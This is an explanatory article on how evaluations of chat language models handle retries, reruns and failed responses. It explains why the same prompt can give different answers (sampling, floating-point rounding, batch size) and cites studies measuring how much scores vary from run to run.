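# Reruns, retries and failed responses in evaluations of chat-based language models

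## What happens between asking a model a question and recording a score?

In an evaluation of a chat-based language model, the model receives a set of questions or tasks, a grader marks each response, and the share of correct responses becomes the model's score. Developers report these scores when they release a model, and businesses and governments use them to decide whether to adopt one. A chat model may answer the same question differently the second time, and some requests return an error message, an incomplete answer or nothing. Whoever runs the evaluation therefore has to decide which response counts, when to ask again, and what to record when there is no answer.

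### The request

A test might contain the multiple-choice question "Which planet has the shortest day?", with Jupiter as option B and an instruction to end the response with the letter of the answer. This question is one item, the basic unit of a test.

In most evaluations, a program called a harness sends the test items to the model. Inspect, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a widely used set of tools for writing harnesses. Its guide divides a test into a dataset of items with their target answers, a solver that obtains an answer from the model, and a scorer that grades the answer. For the planet item, the harness reads the question from the dataset and wraps it in a prompt, which is the full text the model receives, including any instructions. It then sends the prompt through an API, the interface that programs use to reach a model, to the provider, the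 company whose servers run the model. The request also includes settings such as the model's name and a limit on the length of the response. A person can do the same work by hand by typing the questions into a chat window and copying the responses into a spreadsheet.

### One token at a time

The server builds the response out of tokens. A token is the unit of text that a model handles: a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from one occasion to the next, set out the step that the server repeats for every token. The model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. From all the text so far it computes a raw score, or logit, for each token in that vocabulary. Raw scores can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a function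 called softmax converts them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the raw score of token $i$, $K$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. The exponential makes every term positive, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. Sampling means drawing one token at random according to these probabilities.

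A three-token vocabulary can show what temperature does. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives "cat", "ball" and "car" raw scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 as candidates to follow "The dog chased".

| Next token | Raw score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2.0 | 0.659 | 0.864 |
| ball | 1.0 | 0.242 | 0.117 |
| car | 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.019 |

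At a temperature of 1 the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11. They add up to about 11.2, and 7.39 divided by that sum gives "cat" its 0.659. Halving the temperature doubles each raw score before the exponential acts on it, which stretches the gaps: the exponentials become 54.60, 7.39 and 1.22, and "cat" rises to 0.864. (The paper puts this last figure at roughly 0.90, which is a little high.)

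To draw a token, the server's software in effect lays the tokens' probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, generates a pseudo-random number, and picks the token whose stretch contains that number. At a temperature of 1, the stretch for "ball" runs from 0.659 to 0.901, so if the number is 0.70, the sentence continues with "ball". At a temperature of 0.5, the same number gives "cat".

A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero. Hydari and Iqbal explain that software usually treats it as a special case and picks the most likely token each time. This method, called greedy decoding, removes the random draw, but numerical effects on the provider's servers can still change the result.

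Evaluators can no longer choose the temperature for several of the newest models. These models generate working text, called reasoning, before they reply. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting whenever reasoning is on, and GPT-6 Astra has no option to turn reasoning off. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to leave temperature out. The *Claude Fable 5.1* page from Amazon Web Services says that this slightly older model accepts only a temperature of 1.0 or no temperature setting.

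After choosing a token, the server adds it to the end of the text and computes new raw scores from the longer text, so each choice affects the probabilities of all later tokens. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes this loop as continuing until the model produces a stop token or the response reaches its maximum length. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10<sup>93</sup> possible sequences of just 20 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish with a negligible chance of appearing, but responses can vary even when the model strongly favours one token at each step. If the most likely token has a 99% chance at every step, the chance that a 200-token response consists only of most likely tokens is 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 13%. Many of the other responses will say the same thing in different words, but some will end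 in a different answer letter.

### The way back and the grade

The harness receives the finished response along with information about how it ended. In Anthropic's API, every successful response has a stop reason field. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, this field can show that the response ended naturally, that it hit the length limit, or that the model or a filter around it refused to answer. If the service can't process a request, it instead returns an error with a numeric code, such as 429 when the sender has exceeded a rate limit or 500 when something went wrong on the server.

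Grading comes next. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes code-based, model-based and human graders. For the planet item, a few lines of code are enough to find the letter at the end of the response and compare it with B. Code is fast and gives the same verdict every time, but it can reject a correct answer written in a form its author did not foresee. An essay or medical advice needs to be graded by a person or by a second model with written marking instructions. A grading model produces its verdict token by token, like any other response, so the verdict can also vary, even when the response being graded stays the same.

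The harness stores the verdict in a log. After processing the last item, it calculates the score by dividing the number of correct answers by the number of items or attempts that it counts.

### Attempts, runs, retries and reruns

An attempt is one try by a model at one item, and it ends in either a response that a grader can assess or a failure. A run is one pass through all the items of a test, so a run of a 500-item test contains 500 attempts if the model tries each item once.

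A retry is a request that the harness sends again because the previous one failed to produce a usable response. A rerun repeats an attempt, or a whole run, that already produced a valid result. Suppose the request with the planet question meets a server error, the harness sends it again, and the model answers "B". That is one attempt with one retry, and the log holds one valid answer. If the model instead returns a valid answer of "C" and the evaluator asks again and gets "B", the second request is a rerun, and the same item now has two valid answers.

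A retry replaces a missing response, while a rerun asks the model a question it has already answered. If the evaluator keeps the better of the two answers, a rerun raises the expected score even though the model hasn't changed. A model that gets an item right 60% of the time will get it right at least once in two attempts 84% of the time (1 − 0.4 × 0.4). If the evaluator averages the two answers' scores instead, the expected score stays at 60% and the estimate varies less.

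Evaluation software does not always keep retries and reruns separate. Inspect has a setting that repeats an item after an error, and UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* notes that this can include generating the tested model's response again. If the error occurred during grading, the model may already have given a good response, which the software then replaces with a new one. In that case the setting performs a rerun, even though its name includes "retry".

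Other terms vary too. Anthropic uses "task" for item and "trial" for attempt. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide from a group of government institutes (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), also uses "trial", but its "testing run" is a whole set of evaluations covering several areas of ability rather than one pass through one test. In Inspect, items are "samples" and repetitions of them are "epochs".

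### Where the chain can break

A request may bring no response. The provider may reject it because the harness has sent too many requests, a server may fail, or the harness may stop waiting, which is called a timeout. These are service errors, meaning failures of the provider or the network, and they are not evidence of whether the model can answer the question. A request can also succeed but return an empty response, with no error code. Anthropic describes Claude sometimes ending its turn after two or three tokens with no content, typically after receiving the result of a tool such as a calculator.

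If a model reaches the length limit before giving its final answer, the harness receives a truncated response, which may contain sound reasoning but no conclusion. Reasoning models can be cut off even earlier because their working text also counts towards the limit. Anthropic warns that Claude Fable 5.2 can use up a small limit before it starts the reply.

When one of Anthropic's safety filters stops a response, the API returns status code 200, as it does for a normal response, and gives "refusal" as the stop reason. A harness that checks only for error codes will pass the reply to the grader as if it were an answer.

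Sometimes the model gives a complete answer that the grader cannot parse. For example, the model may write "the second option" when the code expects a letter. The model may have ignored the instruction, or the evaluator may have written too narrow a rule, and the only way to tell is to read the response.

The grader can also fail. A grading model may return comments without a verdict that the harness can extract, or the request to the grading model may hit a service error. The test software can fail too, because the scoring code may have a bug or a container may crash. A container is the isolated environment in which an AI agent (a model that uses tools and takes several steps) works.

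A failure by the tested model, the grader or the scorer can leave the same blank in a spreadsheet, so the log has to record which one failed. UK AISI's policy has standard labels for this. Unreadable formats, refusals and empty replies are attributed to the tested model, while separate labels cover a grader that gave no usable verdict and a scorer that produced no result.

### One log, three scores

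A score is harder to interpret because the logged response is only one sample from many possible responses, and because some responses never arrive.

A score is usually an estimate of pass@1, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over the items. In any one run, an item that the model gets right 70% of the time is recorded as either a 1 or a 0. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) explain in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that a single run's score is a noisy estimate of pass@1, and that averaging the scores of several runs gives a pooled estimate.

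Missing answers cause a different problem. The score depends on how the evaluator decides to count them, and the log does not record that decision. In the following hypothetical run of ten items, the model answered eight, six of them correctly. Item 4 failed because of a server error, and the response to item 9 reached the length limit before giving an answer.

| Item | What the log holds | Both failures count as wrong | Both failures drop out | Only the server error drops out |
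|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | correct answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | server error, no response | 0 | – | – |
| 5 | correct answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | correct answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | correct answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | truncated response, no answer | 0 | – | 0 |
| 10 | correct answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | | 6/10 = 60% | 6/8 = 75% | 6/9 = 67% |

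Every column uses the same responses and grades, so the 15-point gap between the lowest and highest scores comes entirely from how two items are treated. UK AISI's documentation gives a four-item example of the same effect. Accuracy is 1/2 if an item that ended in an error is excluded, and 1/3 if the harness grades the unfinished work on that item and finds it wrong.

The right denominator depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. In the invented run, retries could have produced usable answers to item 4, item 9 or both before the evaluator had to choose a denominator. If both items had received usable answers, the score would have been 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on how many of the two were correct.

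## Why does the same prompt give different answers?

Some of the variation is deliberate, because the server normally draws each token at random. The rest remains even at temperature zero, because the probabilities shift slightly with the number of requests the server is handling.

### Models that always sample

Several earlier models have the same temperature limits as GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5 models*, reproduces the error that the API returns when a request to a GPT-5 model sets the temperature to 0.2. Only the default value of 1 works. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's model of June 2026 requires the temperature to be 1.0 or left unset. Users also cannot get greedy decoding indirectly through top-k or top-p. The model does not support top-k, which limits the draw to the k most likely tokens and would make the choice greedy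 at k = 1. Top-p, which limits the draw to the most likely tokens that together reach a probability of p, must be at least 0.99.

Some services accept a temperature setting but ignore it. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, lists temperature as "ignored" for Claude Opus 4.7. A request for temperature zero then returns an ordinary sampled response without an error, and a harness that logs only the settings it sent will record a temperature that was never applied. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* warns that support for settings differs between models, particularly for newer reasoning models, so evaluators have to check each model.

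In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) asked GPT-5 three times to write test cases for the same 43 software requirements because they could not set its temperature. Close to 96% of the test cases were valid in each run, but the number of valid cases changed between runs for 10 of the requirements.

### Rounding and the order of addition

At temperature zero there is no random draw, so a different response means that the probabilities have changed. The change starts with rounding. Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives the example of a format that keeps three digits. Adding 23.4 to 1,230 gives 1,253.4, which the format stores as 1,250.

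Servers commonly run models in BF16, a 16-bit format with even less precision. The smallest BF16 number above 1 is 1.0078125, and any result between the two rounds to one of them. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 as an example.

| Order of addition | After the first step | After the second step | Stored result |
|---|---|---|---|
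| (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 | 0.0043 | 1.0043 | 1.0078125 |
| (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 | 1.0016, stored as 1 | 1.0027 | 1 |

The halfway point between the two available numbers is 1.00390625. If the two small numbers are added together first, adding their sum to 1 gives a total past halfway, which rounds up. If the 1 comes earlier, the small numbers are added to it one at a time. Neither is large enough to take the total past halfway, so rounding removes both. In FP32, a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits, the two orders give the same result for this sum but different results for some other sums.

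A language model adds up thousands of products to compute a single intermediate value, so the order of addition can affect the result at many points. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

### What changes the order

The same additions in the same order always give the same result, so rounding explains the variation only if something changes the order. A common explanation is parallel processing. GPUs, the chips that run most language models, have many cores working at once. If every core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order depends on which core finishes first, which can vary between runs. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation in a passage that Thinking Machines Lab quotes and disputes.

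Parallel computation and rounding don't necessarily make a GPU's results vary. Thinking Machines Lab demonstrates this with a short program that multiplies the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times and gets results that match to the last bit. Its post argues that the same holds for a language model, because computing the model's raw scores normally doesn't require cores to add to a shared total in an unpredictable order. Each core can compute a whole sum by itself if there are enough sums to occupy the cores, and if several cores share a sum, the software can combine their parts in a fixed order. A server that processed exactly the same set of requests twice would therefore return the same responses.

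A server processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how many people are using the service at that moment. The programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, called kernels, divide the work differently for different batch sizes. In a large batch, one core might add four numbers in sequence, as ((a + b) + c) + d. In a small batch, that would leave other cores idle, so the kernel may have one core compute a + b while another computes c + d, and then add the two results. Splitting the sum is faster, but the rounding happens at different points.

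A kernel is batch-invariant if it gives a request the same numerical result whatever other requests are in the batch. Standard kernels often lack this property. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as the first of 2,048 rows. The results for that row should have been identical, but they differed by up to 1,669. Each result was a sum of 4,096 products of up to a million each. The size of the batch is enough to change the arithmetic, even though no information leaks between users' requests. This can happen on other kinds of chip as well as GPUs.

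The server can also divide a single request in different ways. It may process a long prompt in chunks, or reuse stored results for the opening passage. Thinking Machines Lab describes a kernel that works in blocks of 32 values and handles stored and new values separately. It needs five blocks for 80 stored values and 48 new ones, three for the stored values and two for the new, but only four if all 128 values are new. A rerun sent soon after the original can therefore involve different arithmetic even if nobody else is using the server.

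In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared a model's raw scores for a fresh prompt with its scores for the same prompt after an earlier request had left reusable results in storage. They ran the comparisons in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models on servers. With vLLM's standard settings and the model Llama 3.1 8B, the scores matched exactly in only 3 of 14 comparisons.

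### From a near-tie to a different text

Most rounding differences have no visible effect, but they can change the response when two tokens are almost equally likely. Yuan and colleagues show the point at which two responses to the same question split. In one, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "know" had 46.64% and "have" had 46.65%. These percentages imply that the gap between the two tokens' raw scores had moved by about 0.125. If there were only two possible tokens, a shift of that size would raise the probability of one from 50% to 53%, but from 99% to only 99.1%.

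Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how common such close calls are. They tested four open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on a single GPU, using questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. They ran each of ten questions 50 times alongside other randomly chosen questions, and tracked the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at every step until the responses diverged. About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5%.

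The large variations were in tokens with probabilities between roughly 10% and 90%. The raw scores varied by similar amounts at all probabilities, but the softmax function reduces the effect near 0 and 1. The pattern was similar for all four models and all four types of chip. A model's chance of giving different answers therefore depends mainly on how often its leading tokens have similar probabilities and how long its responses are, since every extra token is another chance for the runs to differ. Fu and colleagues suggest estimating that chance from the token probabilities of a single run. This would be cheaper than repeating the run many times, but Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) point out in *GYROval* that commercial APIs rarely expose the probabilities of the answer options.

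Once one token differs, the model computes every later token from a different text. Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated this with Qwen3-235B, a large open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The lab requested 1,000 responses of 1,000 tokens each to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero. The responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. After the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in", 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Further splits produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. When the lab used batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 responses were identical.

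Queens is in New York City, so both versions of that sentence are correct. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether load can also change answers. They ran two models at temperature zero in SGLang, another open-source program for serving models, on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. They sent the problems 8 at a time, 64 at a time and all at once.

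| Model | Problems where the text changed with load | Problems where the final answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 (60%) | 33 (2.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 484 (37%) | 16 (1.2%) |

Each model's overall accuracy stayed within a range of 0.3 percentage points, because about as many answers became right as became wrong. In SGLang's deterministic mode, which uses batch-invariant kernels, the texts did not change.

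### Precision and hardware

In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025), Yuan and colleagues studied the effects of hardware and number format as well as load. They ran four models at temperature zero in 12 set-ups, one for every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They then measured how much accuracy and response length varied across the set-ups. FP16 is a 16-bit format that is more precise than BF16 for numbers of ordinary size. The results below are for AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems.

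| Model | Accuracy spread, BF16 | Accuracy spread, FP16 | Accuracy spread, FP32 | Length spread, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 points | 5.74 points | 0 | 9,190 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 points | 6.00 points | 0 | 9,349 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 points | 0 | 0 | 211 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 points | 1.30 points | 0 | 119 tokens |

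The spreads in the table are standard deviations, and the length figures are averages over the problems. The paper's headline figure of "up to 9%" is a standard deviation for one small model on 30 problems, where each problem counts for 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.04 points.

The small size of the test does not explain the figures for length as easily. The reasoning models wrote far longer responses, with a limit of 32,768 tokens compared with 2,048 for the other two, so an early flip could affect more text. A difference of thousands of tokens can also determine whether a response finishes before it reaches the limit. On MATH500, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave diverging responses to more than 90% of the problems in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

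The evidence on batch size conflicts. Yuan and colleagues found that token probabilities varied more with small batches, and more with four GPUs than with two. Fu and colleagues found more variation with large batches. The designs differ, since Yuan and colleagues compared hardware set-ups while Fu and colleagues repeated the same questions on one GPU, changing the other questions in the batch. Evaluators can't use these results to pick a safe batch size.

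FP32 makes the rounding errors so small that they rarely change a token, although the order of addition can still vary. According to Yuan and colleagues, it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits only for each calculation. This uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept the share of diverging responses below 3.4%.

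Yuan and colleagues also argue that low precision adds to the spread in scores when sampling is on. Their evidence from AIME'24 is weak. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at a temperature of 0.7 in six set-ups and averaged its accuracy over repeated runs. With 16 runs per set-up, the standard deviation between set-ups was 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. With 64 runs, it was 0.4 points in BF16 and 0.7 in FP32, so scores varied more in the more precise format. Ordinary sampling noise could account for most of this variation. On MATH500, the spread was wider in BF16 than in FP32 for all four models.

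### What a seed can fix

A seed is the starting value for the pseudo-random number generator. The same seed normally gives the same sequence of numbers, so reusing it can make sampled responses repeatable. At temperature zero, the seed has no effect because no random sampling takes place.

Even when sampling is on, a seed does not fix the probabilities. In the "The dog chased" example, "cat" has a probability of 0.659 at a temperature of 1, so a draw of 0.660 falls outside its stretch and picks "ball". If a different batch size raises the probability of "cat" to 0.661, the same draw picks "cat", and the rest of the sentence may change. Yuan and colleagues add that a different order of computation can alter the sequence of random numbers, even with the same seed.

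Combining a seed with batch-invariant kernels removes most of this variation. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, describes a sampling method that computes random-looking noise from the seed and adds it to the raw scores. The same scores and seed then always produce the same token, at any temperature. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* gives a similar example with a temperature of 0.7 and a seed of 42.

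Even in deterministic mode, a seeded response can depend on other users' requests. Xin and colleagues tested this in SGLang by batching seeded requests with another request that used temperature zero or top-p. The seeded responses changed in all 20 tests, but stayed the same when every request in the batch used ordinary temperature sampling.

On a hosted service, a user can fix the prompt, the model name and any settings the API accepts. The provider controls the batch size, the GPUs, the number format and the software version, and any of these can change the result. Batch invariance only prevents differences caused by batch size. Xin and colleagues limit their guarantee to a single deployment, meaning one combination of software, GPU type and number of GPUs. Two providers that run the same open model in fully deterministic modes could therefore return different texts for the same prompt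 and seed, and so could one provider before and after a hardware upgrade.

### The cost of deterministic serving

Batch-invariant kernels keep the order of addition the same at every batch size, even when another order would be faster. Attention, for example, is the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones. A standard attention kernel might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 to keep all the cores busy, but the best number of pieces depends on the batch. Thinking Machines Lab fixes the size of the pieces instead. With a size of 256, the same 1,000 tokens always form three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

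The company timed 1,000 short responses from the model Qwen3-8B on one GPU. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds and the first deterministic version took 55 seconds. A version with an improved attention kernel took 42 seconds, about 62% longer than standard. Later the same month, LMSYS reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang's deterministic mode with its two faster attention kernels, and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

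Both tests ran small models on a single GPU. Xin and colleagues tested larger models on four GPUs in November 2026 and found a much larger slowdown. The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. The slowdown was greatest when requests arrived faster than the server could clear them, which is less likely when an evaluator controls how many requests are open at once.

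When a provider serves many customers, making one customer's response deterministic can also slow down the others'. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request in a batch needs a deterministic response, the whole batch has to use the slower kernels, which cuts the number of tokens generated per second by 56%. The paper's system generates tokens with the fast kernels, checks them in a fixed order of addition and redoes any that don't match.

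Other recent systems reduce the slowdown for every request. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a fixed size so that the standard kernels always do the same arithmetic, and it generates 15% to 324% more tokens per second than batch-invariant kernels. Xin and colleagues found that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the variation arises when the server switches between kernels as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, fixes the choice of kernels before the server starts, and it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard serving.

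### Where deterministic serving is available

In November 2026, vLLM still described its batch-invariant mode as a beta feature, and users had to switch it on. An earlier version of vLLM's page on the mode listed NVIDIA's H-series or B-series chips as a requirement, while the current version also lists older NVIDIA GPUs and chips from AMD and Intel. A separate vLLM page covers Huawei's Ascend chips. The tested models include versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

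SGLang's mode at first worked only with dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. By November 2026, Xin and colleagues could also run it with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

A deterministic mode does not guarantee identical results for every model. Qin and colleagues compared raw scores under changes in batch size, prompt chunking, reuse of stored results, and whether the server processed text as part of the prompt or generated it token by token. For Llama 3.1 8B, the scores matched in all 784 comparisons with vLLM's deterministic mode. For Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model that is not on vLLM's list, they matched in 209 or 447 of the 784, depending on the attention kernel. With SGLang's mode, they matched in 291 or 338. A mismatch in raw scores does not always change the chosen token, but an evaluator who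 needs exact repeats should test their own model and set-up.

Developers have also begun to use batch invariance in training. Qin and colleagues report that DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels into the software that trains DeepSeek-V4. Training can become unstable when the probabilities computed during generation differ from those computed during the update, so developers have a reason besides evaluation to want determinism.

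Commercial APIs are further behind. *LLM-42* reported in January 2026 that deterministic serving was used mostly for debugging and verification. In September, Didenko and colleagues wrote that hosted APIs did not guarantee deterministic responses, and quoted a warning in Anthropic's documentation that results at temperature zero "will not be fully deterministic". They attributed this to batching rather than floating-point arithmetic, but batching affects the response only because the arithmetic rounds. For now, evaluators who need identical repeats have to run an open model on hardware and software they control.

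## How far do scores move from one run to the next?

Two runs of the same test can differ in the wording of responses, the answers to individual items and the total score. Wording changes most easily, often without changing the answer. When answers change, some become right and others become wrong, so the total may hardly move. On a short test, though, a few changed answers can shift the score by many points.

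### Wording and answers

In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) measured changes in wording alone, so a reworded response counted as different even if its advice was the same. Nicholson sent two small models requests such as "Provide advice for someone starting a vegetable garden", repeating each request 20 or 30 times. At temperature zero, GPT-4o mini produced about seven distinct texts per 30 responses (24%), and Llama 3.1 8B produced about three (9%). At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every response from both models was distinct.

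Multiple-choice questions make it easier to tell a change in wording from a change in answer. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) ran five models ten times on eight tasks of 100 to 282 questions, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. GPT-4o's results on three of the tasks were as follows.

| Task | All ten texts identical | All ten answers identical | Right at least once | Right all ten times |
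|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a path end where it began? | 46% | 99.6% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Humorous edits of band and film names | 0% | 95.2% | 93.2% | 88.4% |
| College mathematics | 0% | 50% | 88% | 44% |

On the names task, GPT-4o never wrote the same text all ten times, but it almost always chose the same option. In mathematics, half of its answers also changed between runs.

The paper's abstract reports accuracy differences of up to 15% between runs, and a gap of up to 70% between the best and worst possible performance. The second figure is the difference between the share of questions a model got right at least once and the share it got right every time, not the difference between two runs. For Mixtral-8x7B in college mathematics, those shares were 75% and 3%.

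All five models are now old. In 2024, Atil and colleagues suspected that the variation came from batching and other methods that providers use to speed up their servers, because Llama 3 8B gave identical responses when they ran it on their own GPUs without such methods. Thinking Machines Lab's experiments a year later supported this explanation.

A small change in a program's text can change what the program does. In *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to solve each of 829 programming problems five times at the default temperature of 1, then ran the resulting programs on each problem's tests. For 76% of the problems in CodeContests, a set of competition problems, no test produced the same output from all five programs. The figure was 51% for APPS and 48% for HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems. On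 40% of the HumanEval problems, one program passed every test while another failed them all. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the variation but did not remove it.

Those results are for GPT-3.5. Newer models can vary their code without changing what it does. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, Jacopin (2026) repeatedly asked models at temperature zero to write a priority queue, a data structure that returns its most urgent entry first. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 different versions per experiment, and every version passed all its tests. The versions differed only in things like variable names, comments and code organisation.

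Mistral Medium wrote a different program in each of 50 runs, both in Python and in Rust, a language with stricter rules. All 50 Python programs were correct, but only 31 of the Rust programs compiled and passed, so the outcome varied only in Rust, where the model was unreliable. Because Jacopin used a single programming task, the results cannot show how much more consistent newer models are across the range of problems that Ouyang and colleagues tested.

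### Changed answers that cancel out

*ComponentBench* (2026) tests whether models can operate the individual parts of a web page. It reports that GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs, but that 17.3% of the tasks had a different outcome the second time. Since the totals were equal, about 24 tasks must have gone from pass to fail and 24 from fail to pass.

A model's total score can be steady even when its individual answers often change. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models each question in MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, ten times. They called a model consistent on a question if it chose the same option at least nine times. At a temperature of 1, Llama 3 8B was consistent on only 11% of the questions, while Llama 3.3 70B was consistent on 94%. The standard deviation of total accuracy was 0.6 points for the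 smaller model and 0.1 for the larger one. The changes in individual answers largely cancelled out over thousands of questions.

Mixtral-8x7B was an exception. It was consistent on at least 98% of the questions at every temperature, but its total accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.3 points at one temperature and 10.5 at another. One failed run out of ten could explain this, because a question counted as consistent if at least nine of its ten answers matched. The figures may also contain a misprint.

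Repeated runs by agents follow a similar pattern. *SWE-Proof* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 fix software problems with machine-checked proofs, and *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) had ten models operate particle physics software. *AgentLens* (2026) tested GLM-5.1 on coding, and *cua-speedrun* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a test of computer use.

| Study | Items | Runs | Items whose outcome changed | Standard deviation of the total |
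|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-Proof* | 500 | 4 | 70 (14%) | 0.9 points |
| *HEPToolBench 1.2* | 28 for each model | 5 | 49 of 280 (17.5%) | 1.3 points on average |
| *AgentLens* | 32 | 5 | 16 (50%) | 0.9 points |
| *cua-speedrun* | 50 | 5 | 2 (4%) | 1.8 points |

Half of the items in *AgentLens* changed outcome between runs, but each change has a limited effect on the total score, which is a quality index with several components. *HEPToolBench* also averages graded scores rather than counting passes.

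GPT-6 Astra had the fewest changed items but the largest standard deviation in the table. The published figures are only possible if both changed items failed in the same run, so four runs must have scored 91.6% and the other 87.6%. If the two failures had occurred in different runs, the standard deviation would have been about 1.1 points.

### 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason and colleagues had agents make 60,000 attempts at problems from SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real problems from software projects. An agent has to find and change the relevant code, and automated tests then check the result. The study used three open models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for coding) and the larger Devstral-2. Each model was run in two harnesses, a minimal one called nano-agent and a fuller one called R2E-Gym.

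The paper's full design has three models, two harnesses and two temperatures (zero and the one each model's developer recommended). That makes 12 configurations, and 12 × 10 × 500 is 60,000 attempts. The paper describes the design as six configurations with ten runs each, which would give only 30,000. It uses "six" in one place for the combinations of model and harness, and in another for the combinations of model and temperature.

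| Model | Harness | Mean score and standard deviation, recommended temperature | Mean score and standard deviation, temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
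| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

Within a configuration, the highest and lowest of the ten scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. For example, Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym scored from 19.8% to 25.2% at temperature zero. Two runs picked at random would differ less, by about 1.7 points on average given the study's median standard deviation of 1.5 points. If a developer runs an old and a new system once each, chance alone could easily explain a two-point improvement.

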